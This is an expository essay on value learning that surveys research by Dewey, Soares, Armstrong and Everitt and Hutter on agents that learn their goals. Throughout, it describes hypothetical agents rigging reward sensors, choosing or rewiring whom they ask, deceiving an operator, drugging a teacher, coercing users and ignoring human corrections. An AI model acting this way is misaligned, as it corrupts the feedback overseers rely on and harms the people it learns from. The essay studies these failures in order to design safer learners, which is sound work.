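Agents that aren't value learners can have these problems too. A reader of Heinisch's post pointed out a similar inconsistency in AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealized agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI can plan at one step as if its horizon were fixed, then move the horizon forward at the next. Dewey's equation avoids this inconsistency by always planning to the same final step, but a practical version has to give that up. So the result that a value learner welcomes evidence holds for the ideal agent but does not necessarily hold for an approximation.

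The essay considers two ways to avoid this problem. The first is a greedy agent, which picks whatever action scores highest right now. It doesn't plan, so it has no reason to bind its later selves, but all its competence has to come from the scoring function. The essay says this may be enough for flagging every handwritten 9 in a set of images, but probably not for acting in a messy environment. The second is an agent that picks out a few important consequences of each action and reasons about those. The essay describes this option as more interesting but leaves open how to show that such an agent would behave well.

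### What the designers still have to supply

Even an ideal value learner needs at least one acceptable candidate in its set. If the drone's only candidates are the house and the office, their probabilities will add up to 1 even when the customer is having lunch in the park. A text reading "I'm in the park" can then at most move the drone from one wrong destination to the other.

Soares's argument against handwritten goals also applies to handwritten lists of candidate goals. A system that maximizes a function of only some of the things people care about will often push the others to extremes. Suppose every candidate counts happy-looking human-shaped objects, and none depends on their size or moral worth. The best outcome under each candidate then probably contains a very large number of tiny figures, and evidence about which candidate is right can't prevent this.

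London and Mohseni study agents that can draw distinctions they had not considered before. In their example, an arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange and seem to be in pure conflict until they realize that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. London and Mohseni prove that pausing to refine one's values in this way has positive expected utility under broad conditions. Two of these conditions are that the agent expects refinement to leave its valuation of an option unchanged on average, and that it thinks different versions of the option might differ in value. The drone, for instance, might split "deliver to the house" into leaving the sandwich on the porch and handing it over at the door, and then choose the better one. Dewey's equation cannot refine values this way because it only moves probability among the candidates already on its list.

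The second requirement is protection against unforeseen generalizations. Soares retells a parable about a program trained to find tanks hidden in woods. It did very well on the pictures its makers had held back for testing but badly on new ones. In the original set, all the pictures with tanks were taken on a cloudy day and all those without were taken on a sunny day, so the program had learned to measure brightness. Similarly, a value learner trained on examples of happy people and suffering people might learn to value human-shaped things that proclaim happiness. Its designers could easily forget to include an example of a happy-looking animatronic figure with a low rating, because it would never occur to them that the learner needed one.

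A partial remedy is for the system to notice where its training data leave the answer open and ask, but there are too many open points to ask about them all. Soares imagines a system that asks about wind patterns in its first week and elevation in its second, and asks whether people need brains only long after the programmers have lost interest. Taylor and colleagues (2016) later listed first among eight research topics for machine learning the problem of training a system to detect cases that its training data do not settle and notify its operators. The value learner's willingness to ask does not solve this problem. If the evidence rule gives 99.9% to the wrong generalization, a reliable answer appears to be worth only 0.001, so the drone will not give up 0.1 to get it.

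The third requirement is that the agent's concepts survive a change in its model of the world. Soares's example is a system that has to produce diamond. Its programmers define diamond as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, and write a tool that finds atoms in the system's model. Later the system develops a better model of physics, which has protons, neutrons and electrons but does not treat atoms as basic objects. The tool finds no carbon, so every likely outcome scores the same. The system's choices then depend on the tiny remaining probability that the old physics was right.

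In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), de Blanc notes that designers can avoid this problem by defining utility over the agent's observations, since the set of possible observations stays the same when the model changes. He finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about what the agent does to its environment. Dewey's utility functions take the history as input, so formally they also remain well defined when the model changes. But a useful candidate utility function still has to determine from the history whether a sandwich reached the house, which requires some concept of a house. Soares suggests that whenever a system finds a better model, it might return to its original training data and work out again what the labels referred to. In 2015 he thought this was promising but not yet close to a formal method.

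Soares also considers a system that builds a model of its operator and reads the operator's preferences from it. Such a system might already have the information to conclude that people care more about brains than about breezes, but it would still need an evidence rule that distinguishes what the operator wants from what the operator sees. In Soares's example, the operator's friend has to go into hiding. The system can take the friend to safety, or abandon the friend somewhere dangerous and use the savings to improve the operator's life. If the system reports in both cases that the friend is safe, and the operator believes it, the operator may prefer what they observe in the second case.

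## When does it pay the agent to avoid or steer what it learns?

In a footnote, Dewey gave a reason to think that a value learner has no motive to control the evidence about its goal. As long as the agent's probabilities obey the axioms of probability, it cannot purposefully raise or lower the probability of any utility function. For example, a drone that is 50% sure the office is the right destination can send a text whose answer will take its confidence to 0% or 100%. But it can't expect the answer to raise that confidence, because if it could predict the answer "work", its confidence would already be higher.

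This is true of some value learners, but it doesn't follow from the axioms alone. The evidence rule also has to fit the agent's forecast, and designers can easily write a rule that doesn't.

### Why expected learning should cancel out

Suppose a single probability distribution covers both the right utility function and the histories the agent might go through. P(U, h | a) is then the probability that U is right and that history h follows action a. The designers derive both the forecast, P(h | a), and the evidence rule, P(U | h), from this one distribution. Before it acts, the agent can work out the average probability it will give to U afterward:

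$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid a)\, P(U \mid h) = \sum_{h} P(U, h \mid a) = P(U \mid a) = P(U)$$

The first two equalities follow from the definition of conditional probability, since h already contains a. The last is the assumption that the agent's action doesn't affect which utility function is right. If it holds, the expected posterior equals the prior whatever the agent does, and Dewey's footnote is correct.

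The axioms don't guarantee that last step. Multiplying any forecast by any evidence rule gives a proper joint distribution, even if the two were written independently, so the agent's probabilities obey every axiom. But in that distribution P(U | a) may change with a, which means the agent's action helps determine which utility function counts as right.

For example, the drone's evidence rule might give 100% to whichever destination the customer names, and 50% to each if the drone hasn't asked. Suppose the drone has seen the customer's calendar and is 90% sure the customer would reply "work" to a text. Its expected confidence in the office is then 90% if it asks, but stays at 50% if it doesn't. A rule derived from the same distribution as the forecast would have used the calendar, so the expected confidence would be 90% whether or not the drone asked.

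Everitt and Hutter proved a version of this result for an agent that learns its utility function from rewards. Their agent has two sets of probabilities for the next reward, one from its forecast of what the reward sensor will report and one from its beliefs about the right utility function. If the two agree, the agent's expected posterior over utility functions equals its prior. They compare this to looking for milk in a fridge, where deciding to look shouldn't tell you whether there is any, but seeing some should.

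They also give an example in which an agent's forecast of its reward disagrees with its beliefs about the utility function. A chess agent can move to a neutral position, worth 0, or lose the game. It gives a probability of 2/3 to a utility function that scores losing at −1, and 1/3 to one that scores losing at 1, so losing has an expected value of −1/3. But if the agent loses and also rigs its sensor to report a reward of 1, the evidence rule treats the report as proof of the less likely function, because only that function gives a reward of 1 for a loss. This plan scores 1, so the agent loses on purpose. Its forecast gave the forged reward a probability of 1, while its beliefs about the utility function gave it only 1/3.

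Designers could prevent the mismatch by writing the joint distribution first. Everitt and Hutter set one out, but it has to specify how likely each reported reward is, given the true reward and the state of the agent's sensors. They fear this will be too hard to define in most settings. For the drone, designers would have to state in advance how each possible action could distort a customer's reply.

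### Cake or Death

When an agent manipulates the process that selects its values, Armstrong calls it motivated value selection. In his example, named after an Eddie Izzard sketch, an agent thinks it equally likely that the right goal is to bake cakes or to cause deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and each cake or death is worth 1 if producing it is the right goal and 0 otherwise. Before acting, the agent can ask its programmer, without penalty, which goal is right, and the answer will settle the question.

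| Case | Value of asking | Value of not asking | Does it ask? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive: present weights judge later acts | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1 | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 | No |
| Correct formula, answer unknown | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2 | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 | Yes |
| Correct formula, answer "cake" foreseen | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 | No |

If the agent doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, because half the value of three deaths is more than half the value of one cake. The naive agent knows it would bake a cake if the answer were "cake", but it now values that cake at only 0.5. It makes the same mistake as a drone that judges plans by its present weights, so it doesn't ask even when asking uses no resources.

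*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) treats this conflict as one case of a wider problem, in which an agent's utility function is inconsistent with the agent's definition. For example, an agent that maximizes utility under constraints has a reason to remove the constraints.

The correct formula uses the later weights, as the drone did when it chose to text the customer. The agent values a cake at 1 in a world where the programmer says "cake", and three deaths at 3 in a world where the programmer says "death". Armstrong's earlier forum post, *Cake, or death!*, gives the average as 2, so the agent asks the programmer. Armstrong also says that Dewey's paper mixes the naive and correct formulas by not distinguishing worlds that look the same to the agent. This doesn't affect the example, because the two answers produce different histories.

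In the sophisticated case, the agent uses the correct formula but can work out beforehand that the programmer will say "cake". If it asks, it will make one cake, worth 1, but if it doesn't ask, the weights stay at 50% each and three deaths are still worth 1.5. The agent therefore does better by not asking, which Armstrong likens to plausible deniability.

The same agent would be eager to ask if cakes were the easier option. Suppose it could either bake three cakes or cause one death. The three cakes are worth 1.5 to it without an answer and would be worth 3 if it heard "cake", so it would give up as much as 1.5 to hear an answer it can already predict. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) lists both refusing to learn and "learning" what the agent already knows among the dangers of learning a goal while pursuing it.

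### Why the agent is not confused

The agent in the sophisticated case calculates correctly. A value learner's average over candidate utility functions is a fixed function of the complete history. Here that function gives 1.5 to "three deaths, never asked" and 1 to "one cake, after the answer 'cake'", so the agent maximizes it by refusing to ask. The fault is in the evidence rule, which *Cake, or death!* calls badly designed because it changes the agent's weights when an answer arrives but not when the agent knows what the answer would be.

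A comment on Armstrong's 2014 post *Value learning: ultra-sophisticated Cake or Death* gives a human parallel. A child knows that its mother would say it is wrong to take a cookie, but believes that taking one only becomes wrong once she has said so, so the child takes the cookie without asking. This reasoning doesn't violate any axiom of probability, though many people would call it a poor excuse.

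Good's theorem about free evidence doesn't apply to this agent, because asking changes which utility function the rule treats as right. London and Mohseni's theorem about refining values doesn't apply either, because the agent can foresee which way its valuation will move. It values three deaths at 1.5 now and knows that it would value them at 0 after asking.

### Conservation of expected ethics

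Armstrong's first remedy is to require that no action can shift the agent's expected weights. For every utility function U and every action a,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[P(U \mid h) \mid a\right] = P(U)$$

He calls this conservation of expected ethics. It is the equality derived above, but here the designers have to impose it because a separately written rule may not satisfy it. The agent can still learn. If it has no idea what the programmer will say, asking may move its confidence in cake from 50% to either 0% or 100%, but the average is still 50%.

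The requirement removes the motive for ignorance in the sophisticated case. An agent that foresees the answer "cake" must already give cake a weight of 1, whether or not it asks. It will bake one cake either way, so it gains nothing by avoiding the programmer. The 2014 post restates the requirement so that any two actions must lead to the same expected weights, because not asking is also an action and shouldn't serve as a neutral baseline.

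One reader of *Cake, or death!* suggested getting this result by describing the possible worlds more fully. Armstrong's setup has only one world in which the agent doesn't ask. If a world also specifies what the programmer would have said, that world splits into two. An agent that foresees "cake" then knows it is in a cake world even if it never asks. This works if the evidence rule depends on what the programmer would say, and not only on what the agent hears.

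Armstrong compares his condition to the philosopher van Fraassen's reflection principle, which is roughly that anyone who can already tell how confident they will be in a claim later should be that confident today. A reader of a later post compared the condition to a weak form of Desire Reflection. Arntzenius's *No Regrets* (2007) bases Desire Reflection on the maxim that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decisions.

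### Statements that mix facts and values

Even with conservation of expected ethics, an agent can have reason to avoid some information. Suppose it can make either three of an easy option or one of a hard option. One option is cakes and the other is deaths, and the agent doesn't yet know which is easy, but will find out before it has to act. If it gives 50% weight to each being the moral option, it plans to make three of whichever is easy, for an expected value of 1.5. If it expects a reliable source to say "the moral option is the hard one", it will prefer not to listen, because it would then make one of the hard option, for a value of 1. If it instead expects to hear "the moral option is the easy one", it will very much want to ask, because hearing this would raise the expected value to 3.

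The condition doesn't rule this out, because the statement favors neither cake nor death overall:

| | Weight on cake if cake is hard | Weight on cake if cake is easy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent does not hear the statement | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Agent hears "the moral option is the hard one" | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The average stays at 0.5, but hearing the statement ties the agent's goal to whichever task is harder.

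Armstrong had introduced this problem in the 2014 post with different numbers. In that version, the agent gets one attempt to produce either a cake or a death. The easy task always succeeds and the hard one succeeds 10% of the time. If the agent picks at random, its expected utility is 0.275, but once it hears that the moral task is the hard one, its expected utility is at most 0.1. Armstrong concluded that the agent would rather have manipulated or murdered the speaker than heard this.

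Some readers objected that a Bayesian agent doesn't avoid bad news. If an action is worth either 0.1 or 1, and someone reliable says it is worth 0.1, killing that person won't make it worth 1. Armstrong agreed about standard Bayesian agents but replied that conservation isn't guaranteed for mixed statements unless the designers build it in. Both sides have a point, depending on what the evidence rule treats as fixed. If the moral option is fixed before anyone speaks, avoiding the speaker doesn't change it, and an agent that can predict the statement should believe it already. But if the rule counts only statements the agent has heard, avoiding the speaker keeps the easy option half right by the agent's own standard.

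Armstrong's 2016 post *Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough* describes more drastic ways to satisfy the condition. The agent could build a robot that rewires people at random to give one answer or the other, or that predicts each person's answer and rewires them to give the opposite one. If the agent starts with 50% on each answer, neither plan changes its expected weights.

An agent could even gain from such a plan. Suppose it doesn't yet know whether cakes or deaths are easier, and it builds a machine that will find out and then rewire the programmer to endorse the easier option. When it makes the plan, the agent still considers "cake" and "death" equally likely answers, so the plan conserves expected ethics. But the plan guarantees a value of 3, while asking the programmer honestly yields only 2 on average, because the moral option will be the hard one half the time.

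### The conditional version

Armstrong therefore strengthened the condition so that it also applies once we take any fact f as given:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[P(U \mid f, h) \mid f, a\right] = P(U \mid f)$$

Suppose f is "death is easy". The agent knows that if death is easy and it hears that the moral option is the hard one, it will give death a weight of 0. The condition then requires it to give death a weight of 0 whenever death is easy, even if it avoids the speaker. It will make one unit of the hard option whether or not it listens, so it gains nothing by avoiding the speaker.

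The rewiring plans also fail this test if f can be a fact about what the programmer would have said beforehand. Given that the programmer would have said "cake", asking honestly gives cake a weight of 1, while random rewiring lowers its expected weight to 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues later distinguished an "unriggable" learning process, which the agent cannot steer toward an easier goal, from an "uninfluenceable" one, which works by learning facts about the environment.

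An agent built from one joint distribution automatically meets the conditional version for any fact f, as long as its action influences neither f nor the right utility function. The earlier derivation still works with f held fixed throughout. For facts that the action does influence, the condition can be too strong. Suppose the customer will be annoyed if and only if lunch goes to the wrong place. If the customer is annoyed after the drone flies to the house, the office was right, and if the customer is annoyed after it flies to the office, the house was right. Annoyance is evidence for a different destination depending on where the drone flew, so a drone that learns honestly will violate the condition.

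Armstrong wrote that the condition might be too strong to be useful and that designers might have to restrict the facts it covers. The version in the 2014 post covered only events that don't depend on the actions being compared. That restriction avoids the problem of the annoyed customer, but the condition still covers which task is hard.

He was also unsure how to build an agent that meets the condition. He considered starting with rough probabilities for facts and values and adjusting them until the required equalities held, but he did not know whether this could work in general or whether a few extreme values could distort the result. The paper then turns to a different design, which makes the agent indifferent to changes in its values.

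Even an ideal agent of this kind would want to learn its values only to make better decisions. If it couldn't affect the world, it wouldn't care whether it learned them. Armstrong suggests that designers might want to add an extra preference for learning, at least early on, but the agent might then avoid someone whose contrary opinion would make it "unlearn" values it had already acquired.

### How steering could look in practice

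An agent that learns from answers doesn't have to forge any of them to affect what it learns. Armstrong describes several subtler methods:

- It can choose whom to ask, putting certain questions only to people likely to give the answer it prefers.
- It can time a question for when the respondent is particularly tired, or particularly alert.
- It can use leading questions or deliberately ambiguous words, or exploit a term that it and the respondent understand differently.

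The agent can also choose which examples to ask about. Armstrong mentions the trolley problem, in which people tend to react differently to diverting a train so that it kills one person and to pushing someone in front of it, even though the two cases are formally quite similar. An agent that generalizes from simple examples could ask about whichever case gets the reaction it needs.

Armstrong's *Cake or Death toy model for corrigibility* (2016) gives the agent control over who answers its question. There are 100 people called Happy Harry, who will answer "Cake!", and one Gory Gertrude, who will answer "Death!". Before asking its question, the agent incubates the next generation of 1,000 people, in any mix of Harrys and Gertrudes. It can also refuse to ask or remove its own learning process.

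With the earlier payoffs of one cake or three deaths, asking a Harry is worth 1, not asking is worth 1.5 and asking Gertrude is worth 3. The designers might try to stop the agent from choosing Gertrude by requiring it to pick a respondent at random. But the agent could follow this rule and still make all 1,000 new people Gertrudes. A random respondent would then say "Death!" about 91% of the time, and asking would be worth about 2.8, nearly the best score available.

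The problem remains when the agent learns from something other than answers. Everitt and Hutter expect it in inverse reinforcement learning, where the agent infers a person's goals from what that person does, and in apprenticeship learning, where the agent can ask what it should do. In both, the agent could manipulate its sensory data to learn a utility function that is easier to satisfy.

The agent might also interfere with its own updating. Another of Armstrong's 2014 posts, *Proper value learning through indifference*, suggests that the agent could steer what it learns just by choosing the order in which it processes evidence. Exact Bayesian updating gives the same result in any order, but an approximate learner may give more weight to whatever it reads first or last. The post warns that such steering would be hard to detect, because a capable agent may be better than its programmers at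 predicting how its updating will turn out.

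## What condition makes it impossible to manipulate the learning?

An agent cannot manipulate what it learns about its goal if the right goal depends only on facts that its actions cannot change, and its evidence only reveals those facts. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process uninfluenceable. They compared it with a weaker condition, unriggability, under which the agent cannot shift the result on average, and showed what can go wrong when a process meets only the weaker condition or neither. Both conditions depend on the agent's beliefs about its surroundings as well as on the rule for interpreting evidence, so designers cannot check them by inspecting the rule alone.

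### What counts as a learning process

The agent in this model alternates between actions and observations for a fixed number of steps, n. An environment, μ, gives the probability of each next observation after any history and action. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, so it starts with a prior, ξ, over the possible ones. A reward function, R, scores complete histories, as Dewey's utility functions do. A learning process, ρ, is any rule that specifies

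$$P(R \mid h_n, \rho)$$

for every complete history h<sub>n</sub>. This is the evidence rule under another name. The agent picks a policy, π, which is a plan for what to do after every history, and tries to score as high as it can by whichever function the rule selects at the end.

Almost anything fits this definition. The post that introduced the paper, *Learning and manipulating learning*, gives the example of a coin that someone tosses and leaves on a rock. You can visit the rock in an hour, and you want to know which side will be showing an hour after that. You might start with 50% on heads, then become certain of whichever side you saw last. This looks like learning because you update a prior, but if you are allowed to turn the coin over, you can choose the result. The post adds that people generally regard "ask your programmer" as a learning process too, although it is very easy to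 rig.

### One rule, three classes

The paper's main example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Reward is easier to earn in banking, so the banker function gives 10 and the doctor function gives 1, whichever parent the child asks. Each parent might name either career, so there are four possible environments.

The child's rule stays the same throughout, but the class of the learning process depends on what the child believes beforehand.

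| The child's prior | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations are equally likely | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

With the last prior, asking the mother is worth 10 and asking the father is worth 1. The child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask, and learns nothing from the answer. With the other two priors, asking either parent is worth 5.5 on average.

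A process is unriggable if, after every partial history h<sub>m</sub>, the sum

$$\sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid h_m, \pi, \xi) \sum_{R} P(R \mid h_n, \rho)\, R$$

is the same for every policy π. The inner sum is the average of the reward functions, weighted by their probabilities at the end of one history. The outer sum averages over the ways the future might go. The condition is close to Armstrong's earlier conservation of expected ethics, but it fixes the average function and not each separate weight. It also gives the agent a definite expected goal partway through. In the riggable case, "how likely is it that banking is right?" has no answer until the child has decided whom to ask.

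A process is uninfluenceable if some rule η assigns reward functions to environments, so that

$$P(R \mid h_n, \rho) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h_n, \xi)$$

The history appears only in the last term, which is ordinary inference about which environment the agent is in. When the parents agree, η selects the banker function in the world where both say "banker" and the doctor function in the world where both say "doctor". The child can find out which world it is in by asking either parent.

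Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, because no policy can change the average of an agent's later beliefs about its environment. The reverse does not hold, as the example of the child with four equally likely worlds shows. In one of those worlds, the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". If the child asks the mother and hears "banker", the child becomes certain that banking is right while this world is still possible, so banking must be right in it. If the child asks the father and hears "doctor", medicine must be right in it for the same reason. No assignment of careers to worlds can satisfy both, so the child's goal still depends on which parent the child asks.

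### Playing to lose

A chess example shows why the weaker condition is not enough. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent is supposed to want its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions without swapping the sides. If it does and the coin lands heads, it plays white but gets its reward when black wins.

The process is unriggable because the agent has a 50% chance of ending up with each reward function whether or not it makes the swap. But losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one. If the agent would win half the games it tries to win and lose 99% of the games it tries to lose, the swap raises its expected reward from 0.5 to 0.99 (ignoring draws), so it makes the swap and plays to lose.

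The swap violates Armstrong's conditional version of conservation because, given that the coin will land heads, it lowers the expected weight on "white should win" from 1 to 0.

### Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable

Processes like these are also fragile. The 2021 follow-up post *why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* points out that the child's process is unriggable only if the two ways the parents could disagree are exactly equally likely. Suppose the child finds the mother's diary and concludes that she is 90% likely to say "banker", while the father is still 50% likely to say it. Asking the mother is now worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1, or 9.1, and asking the father is still worth 5.5. The child now has a reason to ask the mother rather than the father, so the process has become riggable.

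The post compares this with a household where a ghost has an opinion about the child's career and possesses whichever parent the child asks. Each answer is exactly as likely as before, so the child cannot tell the two households apart by asking. But now the ghost's opinion determines both parents' answers. If the child finds the ghost's diary, the expected answer changes by the same amount for both parents, and the child still has no reason to prefer asking one over the other. The same would be true if the parents had agreed on an answer beforehand.

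Armstrong and colleagues proved that every unriggable process can be replaced by an uninfluenceable one that predicts the same observations and gives the same average reward function after every complete history. The agent's best policy is therefore the same under both. The replacement may need a larger set of environments, but the set of all deterministic environments is always large enough. There are usually more deterministic environments than complete histories, which leaves plenty of freedom to assign reward functions to environments so that the averages match.

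The theorem does not guarantee that the replacement is a sensible account of what anybody wants. Armstrong and colleagues construct a replacement for the child without adding any worlds. In the world where both parents would say "banker", the correct function is one and a half times the banker function minus half the doctor function, even though neither parent proposed giving medicine a negative weight. Where the parents disagree, the correct function is half of each. If the mother says "banker", these two kinds of world are equally likely, and their functions average to exactly the banker function, as required.

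The theorem also applies to the chess agent. A matching uninfluenceable process has to treat "how the coin lands if the agent makes the swap" and "how it lands if the agent doesn't" as separate facts, as if the swap could affect the toss. Playing to lose is still the best policy under that process. The introductory post acknowledges that the larger set may have to include "impossible" environments. A designer who relies on uninfluenceability therefore also has to check that the agent's prior describes worlds that could exist.

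A small change in what an agent can do may make a sound learning process open to manipulation. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a bot that earns reward for letting the right users into the secret part of a forum and recognizes them by whether they know a password. As long as the bot can only request and check passwords, its learning is uninfluenceable. But if it can also send users its own messages, it gains by telling them the password while supposedly asking for it.

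### Losing by every standard

Armstrong and colleagues show that a riggable agent can do worse than picking the easiest goal and pursuing it efficiently. In the earlier example, the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". Suppose that asking the mother now incurs a penalty of 1 under both reward functions.

| | Ask the mother | Ask the father |
|---|---|---|
| Score by the banker function | 9 | 10 |
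| Score by the doctor function | 0 | 1 |
| Score by the function the child ends up with | 9 | 1 |

Asking the father scores 1 point higher whichever career is right. The child asks the mother anyway, because doing so selects the function that gives higher scores. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty, which means that every possible result of the agent's policy scores lower than every possible result of some other policy, according to every candidate function.

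They proved that the best policy for an unriggable process never does this. For a riggable process, there is always some relabelling of the reward functions under which the best policy does. A relabelling keeps the same evidence and the same probabilities but changes which function each answer selects. (The map has to be affine, meaning that a weighted mixture of old functions becomes the same mixture of the new ones.)

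The proof constructs such a relabelling. If a process is riggable, then at some point two actions lead to different expected functions. In the child's case, asking the mother leads to "banker" and asking the father leads to "doctor". Under the relabelling, "banker" selects a function that gives 1 for asking the mother and 2 for asking the father, and "doctor" selects one that gives −1 and 0. Both functions prefer asking the father by exactly 1. But asking the mother selects the first function and scores 1, while asking the father selects the second and scores 0, so the child asks the mother.

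Whether a riggable agent throws reward away depends on the payoffs. With the original payoffs of 10 and 1 and no penalty, the child sacrifices nothing. But by the theorem, the structure of a riggable process does not prevent this behavior. That matters for value learning because the designers don't know the right payoffs in advance.

Like Dewey's value learner, the agent maximizes one fixed function of the history. This function describes the agent's overall preferences, but Armstrong and colleagues note that an observer cannot tell from it whether the learning process is riggable, so they judge the learning process rather than the agent's behavior.

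### The gridworld experiments

To see whether a simple learning program would find these policies, Armstrong and colleagues modeled the child's problem as a grid four squares wide and three high. Money lies one step north of the starting square, a stethoscope one step south, the father one step west, and the mother two steps east. The banker function gives 10 for reaching the money, the doctor function gives 1 for reaching the stethoscope, and both subtract 0.1 for every move. The first parent the agent visits determines its reward function. If it visits neither, its reward function is an equal mixture of the two.

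Armstrong and colleagues trained two kinds of agent with Q-learning, a method that estimates by trial and error how much reward follows from each action in each situation. The standard agent used the rule just described. The counterfactual agent used the function that the mother would have named if the agent had gone straight to her. They stipulated that this was the correct function. They ran the training 1,000 times for each setup.

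| What the parents say | Standard agent's best policy | Score by its own rule | Score by the correct function | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visit the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Take the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Ask the father and do as he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
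| They agree, either answer equally likely | Ask the father and do as he says | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first setup, the standard agent asks the mother a question whose answer it has already learned in training. It does this because its rule gives full weight to the banker function only after a visit to her. Visiting her and then going to the money takes five moves, while the counterfactual agent reaches the money in one. The detour loses 0.4 under both reward functions, so it is an example of sacrificing reward with certainty.

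In the second case, the agent refuses to ask, as in the sophisticated version of Cake or Death. It would score 0.7 if it visited the father and then picked up the stethoscope. Instead it takes the money, which it values at 5 as long as it has no answer, less 0.1 for the move. The correct utility function gives nothing for money, so the true score is −0.1.

The third setup is unriggable but influenceable. Both parents are equally likely to say "banker", but the father is closer. Visiting him and then the right object takes three moves, compared with five when visiting the mother first, so the standard agent asks him. By the correct function, it averages 5.2 when the parents agree, but collects the wrong object and scores −0.3 when they disagree, for an overall average of 2.45. In the final setup, the father's answer reveals what the mother would say, so both agents ask him and do equally well.

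These worlds are so tiny that a reader can work out the best policies by hand. The experiments show that the agents could find these policies by ordinary trial and error, without a model of the parents or a concept of manipulation, though learning was slow in the third setup. The "correct" scores also depend on the designers' decision to make the mother the authority, since nothing in the grid determines which parent is right. If the father were the authority instead, the standard agent in the third setup would be right every time.

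### The reward that would have been written

The counterfactual agent's rule comes from a general method for making any learning process uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues explain it with an envelope. If a new agent has to maximize the reward written in an envelope an hour ago, its goal is already fixed and the agent can only discover it. If the goal is whatever the envelope will contain an hour from now, the agent can write the contents itself. If the goal is the reward that would have been written there had nobody switched the agent on, the agent can still put a note in the envelope, but it gains nothing, because the note contains no information about what somebody else would have written.

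Formally, the designers choose a default policy, π, and define

$$P(R \mid \eta_\pi, \mu) = \sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid \pi, \mu)\, P(R \mid h_n, \rho)$$

For each possible environment, the agent works out what would have happened under the default policy and applies the original learning rule to that imagined history. The result depends only on the environment and a policy fixed in advance, so the agent's actual actions cannot change it. If the default is to ask the mother, the child may still ask the father, but his answer is only evidence of what the mother would say.

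Armstrong and colleagues also describe an algebraic repair, which adds a correction to the reward functions after each action so that their average no longer depends on the policy. This makes any learning process unriggable, but the resulting goals can be strange. Suppose the sandwich drone can either leave the customer alone, which commits it to the house, or ask, and the customer is equally likely to answer "house" or "office". If leaving the customer alone is the default, the repaired drone responds to "house" by adopting one and a half times the house function minus half the office function, and to "office" by adopting half of each function. The average is the house function, just as if the drone hadn't asked, but the drone doesn't do what either answer requests. The counterfactual method avoids this problem because it uses only the original functions.

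### What the counterfactual costs

The designers have to specify the default policy, and the agent has to work out what would have happened under it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) compares this approach with direct learning, in which the agent treats the intended reward function as a hidden fact and people's feedback as evidence about it. Direct learning has the same problem as Everitt and Hutter's joint distribution, because the designers have to supply a formula for how likely each piece of feedback is, given the intended function. The agent can't learn this formula from data because it never observes the intended function. If the formula assumes that people give roughly rational feedback, the agent will misread feedback that it has corrupted.

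The counterfactual approach does not need that formula, but it does require that the agent can learn how people update the reward function, and that they update it the same way in the real world as in the imagined one. This assumption is reasonable for a customer who rates deliveries in an app, but harder to defend when the agent has changed its surroundings so much that the imagined world no longer resembles the real one. Both approaches can also require a lot of computation.

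A more troubling drawback is that the agent may ignore real corrections. Suppose the drone's default policy is to stay at the depot, and its goal is whatever the customer would have asked for in that case. On its first flight, it frightens a child by flying low over a garden, and the customer tells it to keep away from gardens. The customer would not have said this if the drone had stayed at the depot, so the instruction is not part of the drone's goal. Everitt and colleagues warn that a counterfactual agent may disregard an update that people would not have made under the default policy. A direct learner can also ignore a valid correction if its formula leads it to judge the message uninformative.

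This removes much of the reason for having a person supervise the learning. Armstrong and colleagues say that human involvement is useful because people can correct a reward function after they see the agent exploit it. A default policy that avoids influencing people will rarely prompt such corrections, because they are responses to the agent's own behavior. Designers could choose a more active default, but then the imagined feedback would reflect whatever influence that policy has on people.

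Uninfluenceable learning also gives the agent a motive to learn quickly, which can cause harm. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user about their preferences. The interrogation doesn't change the right answer, so neither condition rules it out. The only protection is a reward function that counts the harm to the user, and the agent might not have learned yet that this harm counts.

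### A fixed fact can be the wrong fact

The introductory post illustrates a different limitation with the puzzle of two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth. An AI wants to know whether humans prefer cake or death. It could immediately ask a guard at random and believe the answer, or it could first work out which guard is truthful and then believe that one.

Only the first plan is a proper learning process, though the second sounds much better. After asking a random guard and hearing "cake", the AI knows that either the guard is truthful and humans prefer cake, or the guard lies and humans prefer death. This is a real fact, even though believing the answer will give the AI the wrong goal half the time. Under the second plan, the AI commits to no goal until it has asked the guard it has identified as truthful. If it expects that guard to say "cake" but would find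 death easier to maximize, it can avoid asking, or take control of the guard and force the other answer. The counterfactual fix defines the goal as whatever the truthful guard would have said if the AI had asked immediately.

The condition also doesn't rule out a bad reward function. A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* imagined a process that always selects the same function, which measures how much the human teacher smiles. The learning is uninfluenceable because the agent can't affect this choice, but the agent still has an incentive to inject the teacher with a drug that causes smiling. The commenter concluded that the mathematical approach was probably a dead end without further constraints that separate the teacher's state of mind from the rest of the environment.

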